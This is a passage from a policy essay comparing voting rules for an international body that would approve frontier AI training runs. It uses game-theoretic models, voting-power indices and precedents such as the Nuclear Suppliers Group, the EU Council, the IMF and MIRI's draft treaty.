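Compensating the losers makes majority voting easier to sustain, but members may then vote no in the hope of getting paid. The model also assumes that one refusal to comply ends cooperation forever, but members would be tempted to forgive the offender, so the numbers above understate how hard majority decisions are to enforce.

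The case for consensus is weaker if the model's other assumptions don't fit AI. An approved training run needs only the applicant to build and the states capable of sabotage to hold back. If Japan would never attack a data center, the enforcement problem gives no reason to let Japan block. The argument therefore supports vetoes for members that might sabotage a run more than it supports consensus.

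The model also assumes that nothing changes when a vote fails, but an applicant refused permission might go ahead anyway. And members of an AI body would have a good idea of which side they would be on, since the states with the most advanced developers would expect to be applicants. The working paper found unanimity optimal "for a wide range of parameters", but the published article is more cautious. Its 2006 abstract says only that the model identifies conditions under which an organization adopts unanimity.

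### Each member adds a possible holdout

If each of n members objects independently with probability p, the chance of approval is

(1 − p)^n.

| Members | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| 7 | 93% | 70% | 48% |
| 48 | 62% | 9% | 0.6% |

If each member independently objects to 5 percent of applications, the chance of approval drops below one half once the body has 14 members. For a body of 48 to approve nine applications in ten, each member could object to only about one in 450.

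Members' objections aren't really independent, and some members are far more likely to object than others. Suppose that in the example council the United States never objects to its own project, China objects half the time, and the European Union, Japan, Britain and India each object 5 percent of the time. If Russia always follows China, the chance of approval is about 41 percent. If Russia also objects half the time but decides independently, the chance is about 20 percent. A second rival that decides independently can therefore lower the chance of approval much more than one that copies the first.

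Adding members also leaves the applicant with less of the gain from a deal. In the bargaining model, a deal produced a net gain of 40, and the applicant kept half when one rival had a veto. If seven members can each block and they share the 40 equally, the applicant keeps less than 6. It has to compensate the rival for its loss, then share the gain with every member, including those the run doesn't affect. Less greedy members would ask for less, but consensus lets each of them insist on an equal share.

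### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's history with India shows that what happens to objectors depends on whether they are weaker than the applicant's sponsor. Seven supplier countries founded the group in 1975, after India tested a nuclear device using material that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1992, the group agreed not to export reactors and similar items to any country without recognized nuclear-weapon status unless that country accepted international inspection of all its nuclear activities. India, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and had a weapons program, did not qualify.

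The group is not fully an authorizing body. According to its account of itself, published as IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), governments decide on export licenses individually and the group takes no collective decisions on them. Members set the rules and admit new members by consensus. The closest they have come to approving a project is the exemption the United States sought for India so that American companies could sell it nuclear technology.

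Any of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 45 member governments at the time could have stopped the exemption for India. A first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to hold out. Hibbs (2024) writes in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that the United States had to put direct pressure on some members. India's foreign minister publicly reaffirmed the country's moratorium on nuclear tests, and the group approved the exemption on September 6.

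With 45 members and a 5 percent chance of objection each, the formula gives a 10 percent chance of approval. But it treats objections as fixed, and these objections could change. Austria had the same formal right to block as the United States or China, but a small state that used it against Washington faced serious diplomatic consequences.

The objectors did win some conditions. India had already promised to separate its civilian and military facilities and accept inspection of the civilian ones, and members have to report the transfers they approve. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) lets any member call for consultations if it thinks circumstances require them, but no member can withdraw the exemption alone. Hibbs considers the risk of revocation minimal because it would need consensus. An objector that gives way under this rule therefore gives up its blocking power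 for good. The equivalent for an AI project would be a right to call a meeting about a training run that could be stopped only with the applicant's consent.

New members also need consensus, under a procedure that dates from 1993, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. India and Pakistan applied in 2016. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reported that the annual meeting in Seoul that June decided on neither application and agreed only to keep discussing countries outside the NPT. The group again failed to decide in Bern a year later, with China "stridently opposing" India's bid on the ground that India had not signed the NPT.

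The main objector this time was a great power, China, which made clear it would not approve India without opening the way for Pakistan, an ally it had encouraged to apply at the same time. The United States supported India but could not persuade China as it had persuaded the smaller states in 2008. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former chairman of the group, worked with American officials on criteria that could apply to both countries. One government objected on procedural grounds, and others thought the proposal favored India.

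Admitting only one of the two would make the problem worse, since the new member could then block the other indefinitely. Members could agree that the first to join may not vote on the second's admission, but Hibbs points out that this would compromise the consensus rule. The same difficulty would arise if an AI body admitted one of two hostile states before the other.

China's opposition may also have hidden opposition from other members. According to participants whom Hibbs cites, several important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific did not want to admit India or Pakistan in 2024, although some officially supported India in principle. When one member is certain to object, others can promise support without having to deliver it. An applicant that satisfied China might then face objections from members it had never negotiated with.

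Ten years after the applications, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's membership has not changed. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defense think tank, lists the United States, Russia, France and Britain among India's supporters and notes that majority support is not enough. The group's May 2026 account still counts 48 members, the same as in 2016. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered to the NPT review conference that month, reviews the group's work since 2022 and lists no membership decision. India is still collecting endorsements, most recently from Slovakia in June (The Tribune, *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*).

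India has been able to wait because the exemption already lets it buy nuclear technology for civilian use. Without the exemption, it would have had far more reason to look for suppliers willing to ignore the rules, and there were precedents. Russia supplied fuel to an Indian plant after 1992, and China has kept building reactors in Pakistan over the objections of many members. Both claimed that exceptions in the rules allowed this. The group could hardly respond collectively, because any response would have needed Russia's and China's agreement.

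### The toothfish dispute

The commission that regulates fishing around Antarctica, known as CCAMLR, decides all matters of substance by consensus. Its 27 members include the United States, China, Russia, Britain and the European Union. Many areas need a new catch limit each fishing season, so one member's objection can leave an area without a limit.

For years, members agreed on a catch limit for Patagonian toothfish around South Georgia, an island that Britain administers and Argentina claims. In October 2021, Russia refused, arguing that boats were catching too many young fish and that the fishery should close. Most other members thought this misread the scientific evidence, but they could not outvote Russia, and the limit lapsed.

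After the lapse, the United States held that the commission's rules allowed no fishing in the area until it had set a limit. Britain held that it could manage the fishery itself, and in 2022 it issued licenses under its own law, with its own catch limit. Argentina protested, and the United States refused to admit the fish to its market. Russia continued to withhold its agreement at meetings through at least 2024, and Britain continued to issue licenses.

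This resembles the case in the bargaining model in which the rival's threat to use force is empty. Russia was not going to sink British-licensed boats, so its veto mattered only as much as what Britain would lose by defying it. Britain lost some trade and goodwill, which it was willing to accept, but it might have stopped if other major markets had also closed. An AI applicant would be in a weaker position than Britain if it needed the members' chips, and in a stronger one if it already had its chips and a well-defended data center.

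Blocking also had a downside for Russia if it really was worried about the fish. If it had accepted a strict limit, boats would have operated under a common rule, but instead Britain set the rule alone. A rival that blocks every version of an AI project could likewise see the project go ahead without any of the safety conditions it might have negotiated.

The commission does sometimes overcome an objection. In 2016, after about five years of negotiation, it agreed to create a large protected area in the Ross Sea. Russia was the last member to hold out, and under the agreement the protected area expires after 35 years. An AI model planned at the start of a five-year negotiation would be obsolete by the end.

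### The example council under consensus

China and Russia object to the American project, so the application fails. Voting weights don't matter under consensus, so Russia's objection alone would be enough, even though it has only 4 of the 100 votes. Japan, Britain, India or the European Union could also have blocked the project, as could the United States if the others attached conditions it couldn't accept. India's abstention doesn't block the application under consensus, but under strict unanimity it would, even if China and Russia changed their minds.

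To get its project approved, the United States would have to satisfy China and Russia separately. It might manage to pressure Britain or Japan into silence, as it did with smaller states in 2008, but China could probably hold out for as long as it wanted. If the United States expects sabotage to succeed only half the time, the bargaining model suggests that it would leave rather than concede what even one member with a full veto could demand.

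## Qualified majorities and blocking minorities

Under a quota below unanimity, no member can block alone, but China can still stop the American project if enough other members join it. With equal votes, the number of members needed to block is the total membership minus the quota, plus one.

### From quota to blocking power

In the bargaining model, b is the probability that a project fails if the rival opposes it and the two sides make no deal. To estimate b for each quota, suppose the United States always votes for its own project, China always votes against it, and Russia always votes with China. The European Union, Japan, Britain and India each independently withhold their vote 15 percent of the time.

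| Votes needed to approve | Members needed to block | Chance that the project fails (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 11% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 48% |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 100% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 100% |

If sabotage would succeed half the time, both sides in the model accept the body when b is between 12.5 and 75 percent, so only a quota of five works. A quota of four leaves China slightly short of the blocking power it needs, while a quota of six gives China and Russia a joint veto, and the United States leaves. If sabotage would succeed nine times in ten, b has to be at least 43 percent, and any quota above four works.

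These results depend heavily on the assumption that the four other members withhold their votes 15 percent of the time. If they do so 30 percent of the time, b is 35 percent with a quota of four, which is acceptable to both sides, and 76 percent with a quota of five, which is slightly too high. Founders who choose a quota are therefore guessing how the members in the middle will vote years later. This is harder to guess when members hold unequal votes, and political scientists have developed measures of voting power to help.

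### Being outvoted and failing to decide

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard account of how to choose a quota in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book on voting rules. They asked which rule a rational person would choose for a group before knowing what it will vote on. Collective decisions have two drawbacks for that person. Others may push through decisions that hurt them, and reaching any decision takes time and bargaining.

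The cost of being harmed by others' decisions falls as the quota rises, reaching zero under unanimity because nobody agrees to be harmed. The cost of reaching a decision rises with the quota, slowly at first and then steeply. At a low quota, a member who asks too much for its vote can be replaced by another. Close to unanimity, no replacements are left, so each member gains by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock also count the deals that members never make as a cost of deciding. The best quota minimizes the sum of the two costs.

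Invented numbers for a council of seven show how the best quota moves:

| Quota | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if being outvoted is three times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 125 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 85 |
| 6 | 12 | 25 | 37 | 61 |
| 7 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The best quota is five in the first case and six in the second. It would be seven if being outvoted were six times as harmful. Buchanan and Tullock reasoned that people will want near-unanimity for decisions that could do them severe harm. Their example is zoning, where a city may need nearly all the neighbors to agree before it lets an owner change how a plot is used. They argued in a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, that the cost of deciding is the only rational economic reason to accept anything less than unanimity.

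This seems to support a very high quota for frontier AI projects, since a government could hardly lose a more serious vote. Buchanan and Tullock also noted that people will join a group only if the quota is high enough when the group could harm them more than staying out would. A rival that can sabotage a project would reason the same way.

Two weaknesses of Maggi and Morelli's model apply here too, though. Members of an AI body can guess which side of a vote they will be on, and a refused applicant may build its system anyway. The United States will worry mainly about failing to get a decision, and China about being outvoted, so they will disagree about the quota from the start.

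### Buying votes

Governments can offer aid, loans or trade deals to members of an international body whose votes they want. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that US aid to a developing country rose by 59 percent on average while it held a rotating seat on the UN Security Council. Members of an authorizing body could expect similar offers, and the quota affects the price of their votes.

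*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) presents the best-known model of vote buying. Two buyers compete for members' votes. The first wants a proposal to pass and makes offers to members. The second wants to keep things as they are, and responds with its own offers after seeing the first buyer's. Groseclose and Snyder found that the first buyer often does better by paying for more votes than it needs.

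Suppose an applicant faces a rival that would pay up to 60 to stop its project, in a council whose seven members don't care either way. The quota is four. If the applicant pays only four members, the rival has to win back just one of them, so each must receive 60, for a total of 240. If the applicant pays all seven, the rival has to win back four, and 15 each is enough to make that too expensive. The total is then 105. In general, the applicant's lowest total is the number of members times 60, divided by the size of the blocking minority. (A rival that could exactly match an offer would need a trivial extra sum to win, which I leave out of the figures.)

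| Quota | Members the rival must win back | Applicant's lowest total payment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 105 |
| 5 | 3 | 140 |
| 6 | 2 | 210 |
| 7 | 1 | 420 |

A high quota thus makes approval expensive to buy and blocking cheap. If the run is worth 100 to the applicant, as in the bargaining model, buying enough votes would cost more than that at any of these quotas, even though the applicant values the run more than the rival values stopping it. An applicant that already had several supporters on the council would pay less.

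Paying only some members can cost less than paying all of them. If each member is mildly against the project and needs an extra 20 to overcome this, then at a quota of four the cheapest option for the applicant is to pay six members 40 each, for a total of 240. Paying all seven would cost 245, and paying five would cost 250. Lebreton and Zaporozhets (2012), in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, extended the model to any voting rule, including those that treat members unequally.

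Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, had people play the two buyers and used seven programmed voters. The first buyers did pay for more votes than they needed, and most of the model's predictions about what would raise or lower that number were correct. Its predictions of exact amounts were not very accurate, and it did worse when both buyers had to make their offers at the same time.

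The main theoretical objection to the model also concerns its assumed order of moves, because nothing obvious stops the second buyer from making its offers early. Groseclose and Snyder defend this order by arguing that a proposal for change has to beat the status quo, whose defender can usually respond last. That seems plausible for an authorizing body, where the applicant has to make its case in public before the vote and the rival can lobby other governments the night before.

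When only one side is buying votes, approval may cost almost nothing. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) explains how. Suppose a project would cost each of the seven members 20 and the quota is five. The buyer promises every member a token sum for a yes vote, plus 20 if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each member then gains the token by voting yes, whether or not the vote is decisive, so everyone votes yes. With seven votes in favor, no single vote is decisive, so the buyer owes only the tokens, and the project goes ahead even though every member opposes it.

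The trick works at any quota short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the buyer has to pay every member in full. The trick also requires that the buyer can see how each member voted and that members care only about the result. Governments usually care about their own vote too, because voters at home may punish them for it. If each government loses 5 at home by voting yes, whatever the result, the price rises to 35. Public votes make this punishment easier, but they also let the buyer check that members voted as agreed.

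Members could protect themselves from a vote buyer with a right to switch to unanimity before the main vote. Dal Bó found that the protection depends on how many members must agree to switch. If all of them must agree, the buyer can prevent the switch by compensating one member. If any single member can demand unanimity, such wasteful deals disappear, but any member can then veto a proposal.

### The European Union's two conditions

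The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, uses a qualified majority. For most proposals, at least 55 percent of member states, currently 15 of 27, must vote in favor, and they must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention counts toward neither threshold, so it has the same effect as a vote against.

Thirteen states can therefore block a proposal whatever their size. A smaller group can block only if it includes at least four states and represents more than 35 percent of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47 percent of the population but still need a fourth state to block, even if it is one as small as Malta.

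The EU uses the same majority to authorize genetically modified (GM) crops, which makes its procedure one of the closest existing parallels to voting on AI projects. A company applies, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision. A committee of member states votes on the draft, and if necessary an appeal committee votes again. Members need a qualified majority to reject the draft as well as to approve it. If neither side has one, the decision goes back to the Commission.

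EU member states almost never reach a qualified majority for or against a GM product. The Commission reported in 2015 that they had never done so on a food or feed authorization since the current law took effect. In April of that year, the Commission approved 17 such products in one day, ten of them new and seven renewals, after the governments had failed to decide. The most lopsided case came in February 2014, when ministers considered an insect-resistant maize for cultivation. Nineteen of the 28 governments opposed it, five supported it and four abstained. Under the weighted voting then in force, the nineteen did not have enough votes to reject it.

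Favorable scientific assessments have not settled disputes over GM crops. Some governments oppose the crops on principle or because their voters do, and Germany has often abstained because its coalition partners disagreed. Members of an AI body might split in the same way even after its experts judged a project safe.

The 2017 votes on renewing approval of the weedkiller glyphosate, which followed a similar procedure, show how much can depend on one abstainer. Fourteen states voted in favor on November 9, nine voted against, and five, including Germany, abstained. On November 27, Germany and three other abstainers switched to yes. The 18 supporters represented 65.7 percent of the population, less than one point above the minimum, and would have fallen far short without Germany.

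### Majorities on both sides

A *double majority* in the strict sense requires separate majorities in two groups of members. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, uses one to tighten its limits on controlled substances. The parties must first seek consensus. If that fails, they can decide by two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The decision then binds every party, including those that voted no.

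The original text required two thirds of the parties, accounting for at least half of all parties' consumption of the chemicals, which suited the big industrial users. Governments replaced that condition in 1990 while trying to bring in large developing countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund set up in 1990 to help developing countries pay for the transition probably attracted them more than the voting rule did, but the same double majority governs the fund's committee. The committee has seven members from each group and approves spending on individual projects.

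The second condition now mainly protects the industrialized parties. About 147 of the 198 parties count as developing, so they could reach two thirds alone if they all voted together. But the second condition also requires a majority of the 51 industrialized parties, so 26 of them, or 13 percent of the membership, can block a decision. The parties have so far made their decisions by consensus, so nobody knows whether outvoted governments would comply.

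In an AI body, a double majority would let each camp block decisions collectively without giving any single member a veto. Founders would have to decide which countries belong to which camp, and a government might change sides. The Montreal Protocol used a measurable criterion, since a developing country qualifies for the developing-country group only if its consumption per person of the controlled chemicals is low. No equally neutral test exists for assigning countries to camps in a contest over AI.

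### Relaxing West Germany's arms limits

In the Paris Agreements of 1954, Western governments allowed West Germany to rearm within limits. West Germany joined the Western European Union, a defense organization whose other members were Belgium, Britain, France, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. France had the most to fear from German arms, and its parliament had rejected an earlier plan for a common European army in August 1954.

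The agreements allowed a two-thirds vote to relax the limits on long-range and guided missiles, certain mines, larger warships and strategic bombers. The two-thirds rule did not cover Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's promise that West Germany would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. West Germany had to ask for the change, and NATO's supreme commander had to recommend it. Five of the seven members could then approve it, so France needed two allies to block it.

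The members repeatedly relaxed the list. They raised the limit on submarines in steps from 350 tons to 1,800 by the 1970s, dropped the limits on warships in 1980, and agreed in 1984 to end the remaining conventional ones. France accepted a rule under which it could lose a vote, but the circumstances were unusual. France and West Germany were allies against the Soviet Union, American and British troops were stationed on German soil, and the procedure did not cover the weapons France feared most.

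The agreements treated France's own future weapons differently. Once a member on the European mainland began producing nuclear weapons, the others were to decide by majority vote how many it could hold. France built a nuclear arsenal but never submitted it to such a vote. An applicant that already has a capability can ignore a majority more easily than one still asking for permission.

### MIRI's council of fifteen

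MIRI's September 2025 draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would ban AI training runs above 10^24 operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so all frontier training would stop. The drafters describe the text as illustrative and say they are not experts in international law. Article III would create an International Superintelligence Agency with an executive council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the other ten would serve two-year terms.

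The permanent members would have no veto. Each council member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, including the decision to inspect a site suspected of violations. The agency's director-general proposes changes to the training threshold, and the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus on them. If it fails, a majority of those present and voting decides. The quorum is ten and need not include any permanent members, so six votes can pass a change, or fewer if some members abstain.

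Permission to exceed the threshold is harder to get, because the director-general has to consider the activity safe and two thirds of the council must approve. The examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, so a project to build the world's most capable model would be unlikely to qualify. If the two-thirds requirement applies to all 15 members, an exemption needs ten votes and six members can block it. The ten elected members could then approve one even if all five permanent members opposed it. If the requirement applies only to members who vote, seven votes could be enough when only a quorum is present.

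A group that wanted a large training run could also try to raise the threshold for everyone, which takes only a majority. With the full council voting, that means eight votes instead of ten. But a higher threshold would let the applicant's rivals train larger models too, which might deter the applicant, and the change would require a proposal from the director-general. The council appoints and recalls the director-general by a two-thirds majority, so with all members voting, any six could block an appointment or a recall.

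Six members could also block any decision by staying away, which would leave the council with nine present, one short of a quorum. Voting no is less effective. In a full council, stopping a simple majority takes eight noes if nobody abstains, or as many noes as yeses if some members do. The five permanent members would need only one elected member to join their boycott. A quorum of eight would remove this loophole, but then as few as five votes could change the threshold.

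The United States and China seem unlikely to accept this arrangement, since together they would have two of the 15 votes. A rival outvoted on a threshold change would have the same reasons to return to sabotage as one with no say. A later MIRI design, built around those two states, gives them a much stronger position. The earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) has the parties review a threshold of 10^24 every year but has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

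### Higher quotas for irreversible steps

The quota can also vary with the decision. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considered a project in which the US government builds artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas. She proposed that a board of technical experts decide by simple majority when the stakes are lower and a mistake can be undone, such as when approving a new evaluation method. More consequential steps that may be irreversible, such as using a new model inside the project or resuming training after a pause, would require a supermajority.

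The board would vote before training starts, after the initial phase, before internal use, and before each expansion of the model's access to systems or data. At each vote, the technical team would have to present evidence that continuing is safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. Stopping would be much easier, since any member of the technical staff could start a pause, though a lasting one would need approval from higher up. The proposal does not specify the size of the supermajority.

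She designed this for an American board judging technical safety, and tried to keep strategic questions away from it. Rival governments on an international body couldn't separate the two, and they might disagree about what counts as irreversible. To China, the irreversible step is an American model that leaves China permanently behind. The United States may see a year's delay as irreversible if a competitor outside the body uses it to catch up. Both governments could claim the protection of the higher quota.

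The idea fits changes to a training threshold better. If members lower a threshold by mistake, they can raise it again after delaying some projects, but if they raise it by mistake, developers may train models that a later vote can't undo. A body might therefore lower a threshold by simple majority and require two thirds or more to raise it. MIRI's draft uses the same majority for both.

### The example council under four rules

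If each member has one vote and the quota is four, the American project passes with the votes of the United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain. China and Russia are two votes short of a blocking minority. But if Britain withdrew its support, the project would fail unless India voted for it.

With a quota of five, the project fails by one vote. India, which abstained, becomes *pivotal*, meaning its vote alone would change the result. In the bargaining model, China would pay up to 60 to stop the project, so the United States might have to offer India more than that. China could still try to win over Japan or Britain instead. India would also be well placed to demand access to the finished model or advanced chips, even if it had no safety concerns.

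The EU's two conditions give a different result. Four members are 57 percent of seven, just above the required 55 percent, and they hold 70 of the 100 votes, above the required 65, so the project passes without India. Even if India voted against it, the three opponents would hold only 30 votes, and they would need more than 35 to block it. The EU also requires at least four members for a blocking minority. In a council this small, that rule would mean the weights never mattered, because any four members could already block by number. Without it, the United States could block any decision alone with its 40 votes. Requiring two members would be a reasonable compromise.

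The fourth rule requires a majority of the United States, European Union, Japan and United Kingdom and also a majority of China, India and Russia. All four members of the first group vote yes, but no member of the second does, so the project fails. China could not have blocked the project alone, because India and Russia form a majority of their group. China needs only one of them to withhold its vote too, so if Russia always follows China's lead, China has a veto in practice.

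| Rule | Result | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | Passes | Any four members |
| Five of seven | Fails by one vote | Any three members |
| 55% of members with 65% of weight | Passes | The United States alone, or two members if the rules require at least two |
| Majority in both groups | Fails | Any two members of the same group |

The same rules would apply if the council later voted on stopping an approved American project. To block it, the United States would need three allies under a quota of four and two under a quota of five. Under the double majority, it would need only one, which could be the European Union, Japan or Britain.

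## Votes weighted by money or computing power

If each member of the example council has one vote, Russia counts for as much as the United States, and the United States would have little reason to submit its projects to the council. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, and the World Bank deal with this problem by giving larger contributors more votes.

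However, a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. From 1958 to 1972, the six members of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, held 17 votes, and a proposal normally needed 12. France, Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Because the other five all had even numbers of votes, they could never cast exactly 11 in favor, so Luxembourg's vote could not change the outcome under this rule.

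### Counting swings

A group of members is a *winning coalition* if its votes reach the quota. A member has a *swing* in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member's votes.

Suppose the example council needs 67 of its 100 votes to approve a project. Its seven members can vote yes or no in 128 combinations, and the yes votes form a winning coalition in 38 of them. The other six members have only 60 votes between them, so all 38 winning coalitions need the United States, which gives it 38 swings. China belongs to 29 winning coalitions and has 20 swings, because 20 of those coalitions would lose without it.

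The most common measure of voting power is the *Banzhaf index*. The absolute index is a member's swings divided by the number of ways the other members can vote, which is 64 here. China's is 20/64, or 31 percent, which is the chance that its vote would decide the result if every other member voted by tossing a coin. The normalized index is a member's share of all the swings in the council, which total 90.

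The sociologist James Coleman wanted to separate the power to stop decisions from the power to bring them about. His *power to prevent action* is a member's swings divided by the number of winning coalitions:

power to prevent = swings / winning coalitions.

The United States' *power to prevent action* is 38/38, or 1, so it has a veto. China's is 20/38, or 0.53. Coleman's *power to initiate action* divides a member's swings by the number of losing coalitions, which is 128 − 38 = 90. The United States scores only 0.42 on this measure because it can stop any project but needs other members' votes to approve one.

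In the *Shapley-Shubik index* (1954), members add their votes one at a time in a random order, and the pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

| Member | Votes | Swings | Power to prevent | Banzhaf (normalized) | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 38 | 1.00 | 42% | 55% |
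| China | 20 | 20 | 0.53 | 22% | 18% |
| European Union | 15 | 12 | 0.32 | 13% | 11% |
| Japan | 8 | 8 | 0.21 | 9% | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6 | 0.16 | 7% | 5% |
| India | 6 | 4 | 0.11 | 4% | 3% |
| Russia | 4 | 2 | 0.05 | 2% | 1% |

The normalized Banzhaf figures are close to the members' shares of the votes, but they do not show that only one of the seven members has a veto. The power to prevent is a more useful measure for a body that approves AI projects.

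The American project passes with 70 votes. China, India and Russia have 30 between them and would need 34 to block it. To reach 34, China and Russia would need the support of either the European Union or two of Japan, Britain and India.

### How the quota creates vetoes

If the votes add up to 100, a member with w votes has a veto once the quota exceeds 100 − w. In the example council, the United States has a veto at any quota above 60, China above 80, and the European Union above 85. Founders can therefore create a veto through their choice of quota, without writing one into the treaty.

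| Power to prevent | Quota of 51 | Quota of 67 | Quota of 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| China | 0.17 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| European Union | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Japan | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| United Kingdom | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| India | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Russia | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Share of all possible votes that pass | 49% | 30% | 13% |

At a quota of 51, China has no more power than the European Union, even though it has five more votes. At 81, it has as much power as the United States, even though it has half as many votes. But choosing 81 to satisfy China would leave Russia with no blocking power, putting it in Luxembourg's position. No combination of the other members' votes adds up to 77, 78, 79 or 80, so Russia's four votes can never bring a coalition up to 81.

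A rule that gives a member a veto also makes it harder for that member to pass its own proposals. In 1943, the United States expected to hold about a third of the votes in the planned IMF and wanted major decisions to need four fifths. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, preferred simple majorities. *The use of Coleman's power indices* (Leech 2002) reports that Keynes told a colleague the rule would restrict the changes America could obtain as much as it would help America stop changes it disliked. The Americans insisted on their veto because they didn't trust the new institutions. In an AI body, a government that is both a likely applicant and a likely rival would face the same choice. At a quota of 67, the United States can block any Chinese project but needs other members' votes to approve its own.

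### Coalitions are not equally likely

All of these measures count possible coalitions regardless of how likely they are to form. The Banzhaf index and Coleman's measures give every coalition the same weight, so China and Russia joining the United States against Japan counts as much as China and Russia voting together. Leech defends this as a way to isolate the effect of the rules, since every member has the right to vote either way. Coleman (1968) warned in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* that his analysis does not provide a basis for predicting behavior, though it can contribute to predictions.

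A rival's decision whether to join depends on how it predicts the members will vote. If they vote as they did in the estimates for equal votes, with the four members in the middle each withholding their vote 15 percent of the time, the project fails about 20 percent of the time at a quota of 67. The bargaining model's b is therefore about 0.20, while China's power to prevent is 0.53. The two differ because the members in the middle lean toward the United States. If those members withheld their votes 30 percent of the time, b would be 0.45.

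In the bargaining model, both sides would accept b = 20 percent if sabotage would succeed half the time. If it would succeed nine times in ten, China needs at least 43 percent and would keep its threats at 20 percent. A founder relying on the power index would think China had enough.

Coleman also objected that the Shapley-Shubik index treats a vote as a contest over a fixed prize that the winners divide. A law or a public project affects everyone, and the winners can't divide it among themselves. An AI approval probably involves both kinds of outcome, because the risks of a training run fall on every member, while the concessions that members demand for their votes can go to some and not others.

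### The IMF's 85 percent rule

Most IMF decisions, including those on individual loans, need half the votes, but the most important ones need 85 percent. The United States has 16.49 percent, so the other 190 members together fall 1.5 points short. The next largest members, Japan and China, have about 6 percent each. Brazil, Russia, India and China together have 13.5 percent, which isn't enough to block decisions that need 85 percent.

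Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated Banzhaf indices for all 191 members. The United States has 23.26 percent of the power when a decision needs half the votes, but 2.90 percent when it needs 85 percent, the same as Japan, China and Germany.

The second result looks absurd, since only the United States can block a proposal alone. It follows from the assumption that members vote at random. If 191 governments tossed coins, they would hardly ever reach 85 percent, and when they did, the margin would usually be tiny. Almost every winning coalition would then fail without Japan's 6 percent, so the formula gives Japan nearly the same power to prevent as the United States. (Leech wrote that at 85 percent only the American power to prevent stays well above zero. That can't be right for Japan, because in his own formulas the power to prevent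 is proportional to the Banzhaf index.) In practice, the IMF's members look for consensus before they vote, and most proposals that reach 85 percent have votes to spare.

Petróczy found that members' power comes closest to matching their share of the votes at a threshold of 58 or 59 percent. At 58 percent, the United States would have 16.93 percent of the power. But only 26 percent of all possible coalitions could pass a decision at that threshold, compared with about half under a simple majority.

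A member can also support a decision in the organization and then hold it up at home. In December 2023, the IMF's governors voted to increase every member's contribution by half. (The IMF calls these contributions "quotas", but they are not the number of votes needed to pass a proposal.) Governors with 92.86 percent of the votes backed the increase (IMF, 2023). The United States must have been among them, because the other members together hold less than 85 percent of the votes.

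Governments then had to consent formally. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the US Congress had still not approved the quota increase, even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported it. Congress had left it out of a spending bill in March, and some Republicans thought the deal favored China. The IMF published *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* in November 2025, and another paper with the same title followed in May 2026. If members of an AI body had to ratify its decisions at home, a legislature could block a project that its own government had voted for.

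Votes based on money also go out of date, and the members that benefit can block an update. China's share of the World Bank is about 6 percent, less than half of what the bank's own formula suggests, according to The Business Times' *China's funding of development institutions up sharply*. American and other Western officials have resisted changes that would give China more votes at the World Bank or the IMF. The United States would lose its IMF veto if its share fell by only 1.5 points, unless members also raised the voting threshold. They raised it from 80 to 85 percent in the 1970s as the American share declined.

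Large members also have influence beyond their formal votes that power indices don't capture. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* describes how the IMF scaled back its work on climate and gender under pressure from Washington.

### Intelsat's changing majorities

Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, is a closer parallel to a joint AI project. In 1964, the United States could have built such a system alone, but it gave up some control to gain the goodwill that an international one would bring.

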